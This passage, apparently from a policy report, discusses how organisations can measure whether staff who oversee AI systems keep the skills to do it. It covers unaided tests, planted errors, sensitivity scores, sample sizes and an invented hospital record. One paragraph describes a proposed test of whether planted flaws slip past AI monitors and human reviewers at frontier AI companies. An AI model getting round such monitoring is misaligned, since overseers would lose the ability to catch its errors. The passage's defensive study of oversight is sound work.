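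| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | System logs; no required test of overseers | Logs are continuous; deployer keeps them at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Risks to people's rights and oversight arrangements | Before first use, then if an element changes |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Any organisation that adopts it | Foreseeable benefits and harms | Organisation decides, with guidance |
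| NIST framework | Any organisation that adopts it | How it assesses operators' proficiency | Organisation decides |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal department | Impact level, replacement of human judgement, plans to log overrides | Yes, on a schedule and after changes |
| System cards | AI developer | Mainly tests of the model | With new models |

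## How the effect on understanding could be measured and recorded

The health insurer could keep its records in order even as its reviewers forgot how to price a policy, because no rule required anyone to test them. Before the insurer can test them, it has to decide what they must still be able to do without the AI. In January 2026, Lin and colleagues proposed a way to decide this. They call the minimum a person needs the Cognitive Integrity Threshold.

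### The least an overseer must understand

A person is above the threshold if she understands a task well enough to oversee the AI that does it. She must be able to check a result (verification), rebuild the reasoning behind it (reconstruction) and know where that reasoning stops holding (boundary awareness). These three capacities correspond to the parts of verifiable understanding. Lin and colleagues add that she must be able to do the reconstruction under time pressure, and must stop or call in someone else when evidence is missing or the risk is too high. In their view, strength in one capacity cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, a reviewer who calculates premiums perfectly is still dangerous if she never notices that half of an applicant's medical history is missing.

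They offer a template with three entries for each job, and fill it in for several fields.

| Entry | Software engineering | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| What people must still understand | What the code assumes, how it can fail and why it has its present design | Which diagnoses are possible, which findings conflict and when to call for help |
| Checks without AI | Diagnose planted bugs; trace the cause of a past failure | Reason through a case without an AI summary; find planted errors in a patient's chart |
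| Signs of failure | Engineers hand every bug back to the AI; hidden faults build up | Staff follow flawed recommendations in urgent cases |

Lin and colleagues say that the threshold does not require programmers to memorise syntax or doctors to diagnose patients without AI. The claim about doctors is hard to reconcile with their own checks, because a doctor who lists the possible diagnoses unaided and spots the conflicts between them has done much of the diagnosis.

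If staff fall below the threshold, the organisation can redesign the system, for example by making reviewers state their own view before they see the AI's. It can also change the human role by adding a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to a team that can handle it. Lin and colleagues also argue that blame should fall on the people who had control. If the insurer gave each reviewer ten seconds per proposal, the managers who set that pace should be held responsible for the wrong premiums.

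This position paper contains no experiment, no validated test and no number for the threshold. It also claims that oversight often collapses abruptly instead of declining gradually, because the AI makes up for lost understanding until something unusual happens. That would explain why a loss stays hidden, but not why the ability should drop suddenly. The ability could still decline steadily, for example if reviewers caught 60 per cent of errors one year, 50 the next and 40 the year after. An organisation can choose a minimum, as a driving examiner does, without finding a point at which ability suddenly drops. It then has to justify that minimum by the harm that errors would cause if performance fell below it.

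### A baseline, then unaided tests

The insurer should test its reviewers before it introduces the AI, using new cases for which independent experts have agreed on the correct answers. If it first tests them a year later, it can't find out how well they would have scored before they used the AI.

Scores people get with AI available are a poor measure of what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for the AI got 0.22 more correct answers a minute in the middle stage than in the final one, while those who never asked got 0.15 fewer.

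In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that AI developers' usage data cover millions of conversations but do not show whether users can do the task alone. Experiments do measure this, but the ones Fan reviews have at most about a thousand participants.

Nuclear power offers a model for repeating the test. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, US reactor operators must pass an operating test every year. To keep an active licence, they must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who works fewer shifts than that must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

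An organisation also has to act before its staff's ability falls to the minimum, because retraining takes time. Suppose staff lose 10 per cent of their ability each quarter and new training starts to help only after three quarters. To stay at or above the minimum until then, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times the minimum. If a hospital begins retraining its doctors on the day they fall to the minimum, they will be below it for most of a year.

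### Planting errors and counting false alarms

Kasneci and Kasneci note that reviewers who approve nearly everything may have an excellent AI system or may have stopped checking its work. Planting known errors shows which is true, and the manager of the claims reviewers could do this. Whoever runs the test would have to remove any errors the reviewers miss before they do harm. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes such a test for companies whose AI agents do research and whose AI monitors check most of it. The companies would report how many planted flaws got past both the monitors and the human reviewers. As of November 2026, nobody had published the result of such a test of the reviewers.

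A hospital needs to test clinicians both with and without the AI, because the two tests measure different things. Showing clinicians a deliberately wrong AI recommendation tests for automation bias, and *MDEF-AI* (2026) suggests recording the share of such recommendations that they accept without challenge. Giving them the same case without the AI tests whether they could have found the error themselves.

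The organiser also has to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected every case would catch every error. A standard measure from the study of perception combines the two:

sensitivity = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound cases rejected)

Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors and rejects 5 per cent of sound cases. Her sensitivity is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5. A year later she catches 90 per cent of errors but rejects 30 per cent of sound cases. Her sensitivity has fallen to 1.28 + 0.52, or 1.8, so she has become worse at telling good work from bad even though she catches more errors.

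According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures sensitivity with a standard error of about 0.25. Such a test can detect a large loss of sensitivity but not a small one.

### Who should have the AI, and when?

A comparison group is easier to defend if everyone in it will eventually get the AI. The organisation can introduce the AI to teams in random order and test all of them at each stage, so the teams still waiting show what would have happened without it.

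*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) adds people who start with the AI and lose it at different times, along with some who always have it and some who never do. Invented results show how this helps.

| History with the AI | Tested with AI? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never had it | No | 70 |
| First use today | Yes | 84 |
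| Had it all year | Yes | 80 |
| Had it all year, lost it today | No | 62 |

The AI raises scores by 10 points for people who have used it all year, compared with 14 on first use. Testing people after the AI is taken away measures what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, which here is 62 − 70, or −8 points. A trial that only compared people who always had the AI with people who never did would measure the 10-point gain but not the 8-point loss.

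Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. Their own trial design assumes the AI stays the same throughout. A hospital may be able to arrange that with its supplier for a few months, but is unlikely to manage it for the years over which a skill might fade.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to the Polish colonoscopy study. Random assignment would have answered some of them, such as the differences between the earlier and later patients. Another objection is that the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, although the share of patients with at least one did. Researchers should therefore name their main measure before they see the results, so that nobody can pick the more alarming or more reassuring one afterwards.

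Experienced staff and beginners need separate scores. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (2026) separates deskilling in experienced doctors from never-skilling in trainees. Fan adds that a person can be an expert in one field and a beginner in another, as the professional developers were when they learned Trio. Job titles are therefore a rough guide to expertise, and a score from before the AI was introduced is a better one.

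Some tests should come weeks after people last used the AI, and they should be able to detect gains as well as losses. Fan describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the gain remained after a week. In Barcaui's trial, chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower than the comparison group on a surprise test after 45 days.

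### How many cases does it take?

In the Polish study, the unaided detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. Suppose a hospital wants to be able to detect a fall of that size. It must first decide how often it can tolerate being wrong. At the usual 5 per cent level, it will report a change in 5 per cent of comparisons where nothing has changed. With 80 per cent power, it will detect a real fall of six points four times out of five. The number of colonoscopies it needs in each period is roughly

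*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With 0.284 and 0.224, this is 7.84 × 0.377 / 0.0036, or about 820. A slightly more exact version of the formula gives 825. The Polish researchers had 795 colonoscopies before and 648 after, so they had about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a true fall of six points.

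Smaller falls take far more cases to detect, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the rates. To detect a fall of three percentage points, the hospital would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period. A comparison group adds to the number, since chance affects its rates too. If the comparison hospital's rate stayed at 28.4 per cent, each hospital would need about 1,700 colonoscopies in each period, or 6,800 in all.

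A small clinic with 100 unaided colonoscopies in each period would have only about a 16 per cent chance of detecting the six-point fall. Its doctors' rate would have to fall by about 16 points, to less than half its starting level, for the clinic to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The clinic would therefore learn very little from finding no significant change.

Eight or nine such clinics could reach 825 by pooling their data. They should compare each clinic with its own baseline before combining the changes. Otherwise the overall rate could fall just because a clinic with a low rate contributed more cases in the second period. Including many doctors also helps, because a thousand colonoscopies by two doctors are weak evidence about other doctors.

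Planted cases, where the correct answer is already known, can reduce the number of cases needed to detect a change in doctors' skill. Most patients in the Polish study had no recorded adenoma, so many colonoscopies could not show whether the doctor would have missed one. Suppose instead that doctors watch recordings with known polyps and find 75 per cent of them at first. If their detection rate then fell by a fifth, about the same proportion as in Poland, they would find 60 per cent. About 150 viewings in each period would be enough to detect that fall.

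### A record that fits on one page

The following record is an illustration. The hospital, the AI system and all the figures are invented.

| Entry | Record after 12 months |
|---|---|
| Field | Finding fractures on X-rays in the emergency department |
| People affected | 24 experienced doctors and 12 trainees |
| Understanding to be kept | Find a fracture without the AI, point to the sign of it and recognise an X-ray too unclear to judge |
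| Unaided test | 40 new X-rays per person, 20 of them with a fracture |
| Baseline | Experienced doctors found 82% of fractures; trainees found 52% |
| Latest unaided result | Experienced doctors 80%; trainees 61% |
| Comparison hospital without AI | Experienced doctors went from 81% to 82%; trainees from 51% to 74% |
| False alarms | Between 7% and 9% in every group and both tests |
| Estimated effect of AI | Experienced doctors −3 points (95% confidence interval −10 to +4); trainees −14 points (−26 to −2) |
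| Direction of effect | Experienced doctors: unknown. Trainees: degraded. AI's findings: partly obscured, because specialists could not see the fracture in 6 of 40 correct findings |
| Confidence | Low for experienced doctors; moderate for trainees, because nobody assigned the AI at random |
| Who checked | Two radiologists from a third hospital, with no ties to the supplier |
| Action triggered | Trainees record their own reading before they see the AI's, with a new test in six months; the hospital pools experienced doctors' results with four others; doctors order a CT scan when only the AI sees a fracture |

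The trainees found more fractures than they had a year earlier, so without a comparison group the hospital would have recorded an improvement. But they improved by only 9 points, while trainees at the other hospital improved by 23. For the experienced doctors, "unknown" is more accurate than "no effect", since the data are compatible with a loss of 10 points.

To discover the obscured findings, the hospital had to take correct AI answers, confirmed by CT scans, and ask specialists whether they could see the evidence for them in the X-ray. The unaided scores could not have revealed these findings. The AI may be detecting a real sign that people have not learned to see. If researchers identify that sign and teach it, the entry could later change to "improved".

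### Taking away a tool that helps

Testing doctors without the AI could harm patients. If the software raised detection by 4 percentage points, doctors who did 825 colonoscopies without it would find adenomas in about 33 fewer patients. An ethics committee could reasonably refuse to allow that just to measure doctors' skill.

The hospital in the example avoids the problem because its doctors take the test on stored X-rays. At a minute and a half per image, the test takes each doctor an hour. In daily work, doctors can record their own reading, then look at the AI's before they treat the patient. This delays treatment only a little. Recorded colonoscopies are a weaker test because they don't show how well a doctor steers the camera. Hospitals could supplement them with colonoscopies from days when the software is unavailable anyway.

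### Training to the test

Staff may learn to spot the kinds of error that examiners usually plant. Investigators found a similar weakness in pilots' drills after the crash of Air France flight 447.

Examiners can use new cases each time, include kinds of error that have not appeared before, and have different people write the test and train the staff. If the cases resemble real work closely enough, preparing for the test also prepares people for the work. But planted errors only measure how well people find the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, so the record should name those kinds.

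Lin and colleagues warn that even well-designed checks become a formality when an organisation rewards only speed. They recommend using checks selectively and giving workers credit for time they spend on verification.

### Watching the staff

An employer could use scores from tests taken without AI to decide whom to dismiss. Staff who fear this have a reason to cheat or to oppose the tests, and their fear is sensible if the employer hasn't promised to rule this out.

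Greengrass proposes testing clinicians periodically without AI, keeping the results private, and using them to help adjust how much support each clinician later receives. A hospital could follow this by giving each score only to the clinician who earned it and publishing group averages. It should pool very small groups, since two trainees who know their average can each work out the other's score. Complete privacy would be hard to defend if a test revealed an immediate danger to patients, so the hospital should say in advance which results it would disclose. Lin and colleagues blame the loss of understanding mainly on how organisations design the work, which is another reason not to punish clinicians for a low average.

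### Skills that nobody needs any more

Some skills are not worth spending time on. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and errors usually do little harm. They think language models are different because the models are less reliable and affect broader abilities such as judgement and critical thinking.

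A good record would let the hospital enter "none" for the understanding it needs to keep, provided it gives a reason. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* gives several acceptable reasons. The organisation may have another reliable check, or it may be able to bring in an expert in time or stop the work safely until the AI is running again.

In a simulation from the same paper, an organisation with an excellent automated checker kept no routine practice because practice no longer seemed worth its cost. While the checker worked, the organisation caught 99.3 per cent of errors. When the checker first failed after a long period of working, staff caught 21.5 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at an organisation with a weaker checker. Over many years, including the periods when the checkers failed, the organisation with the excellent checker still missed fewer errors in total.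 Keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors at any time would have raised its costs by about 15 per cent. That could be worthwhile for an intensive care unit but not for a firm that can correct its mistakes a week later. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so a real organisation would have to measure its own.

### Changes too slow or too widely shared to see

A software firm cannot tell from its own records that programmers everywhere are writing fewer public explanations. A hospital also cannot detect a decline that began in medical school, because its new doctors' scores will already be lower when they take the baseline test. Once every hospital uses the same AI, none can serve as the comparison group.

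It would be best for bodies that cover a whole profession to do part of the measuring. Every few years, they could give a random sample of members the same test, taken without AI, and reuse some secret questions so that scores from 2027 and 2037 could be compared. The scores could reveal a decline but would not prove that AI caused it. Comparing regions or specialties that adopted AI at different times would provide some evidence about the cause.

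Large platforms could also supply data. Fan describes a study of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform with built-in tests. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the problems it could solve. Their later scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. Fan proposes a similar study of general chatbots, which would link consenting users' usage records to separate tests taken without AI. A government considering limits on AI's accuracy would first need this kind of data.

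Professions that want such a comparison have to start soon, because they can't go back and test people who learned the work before AI was in use.
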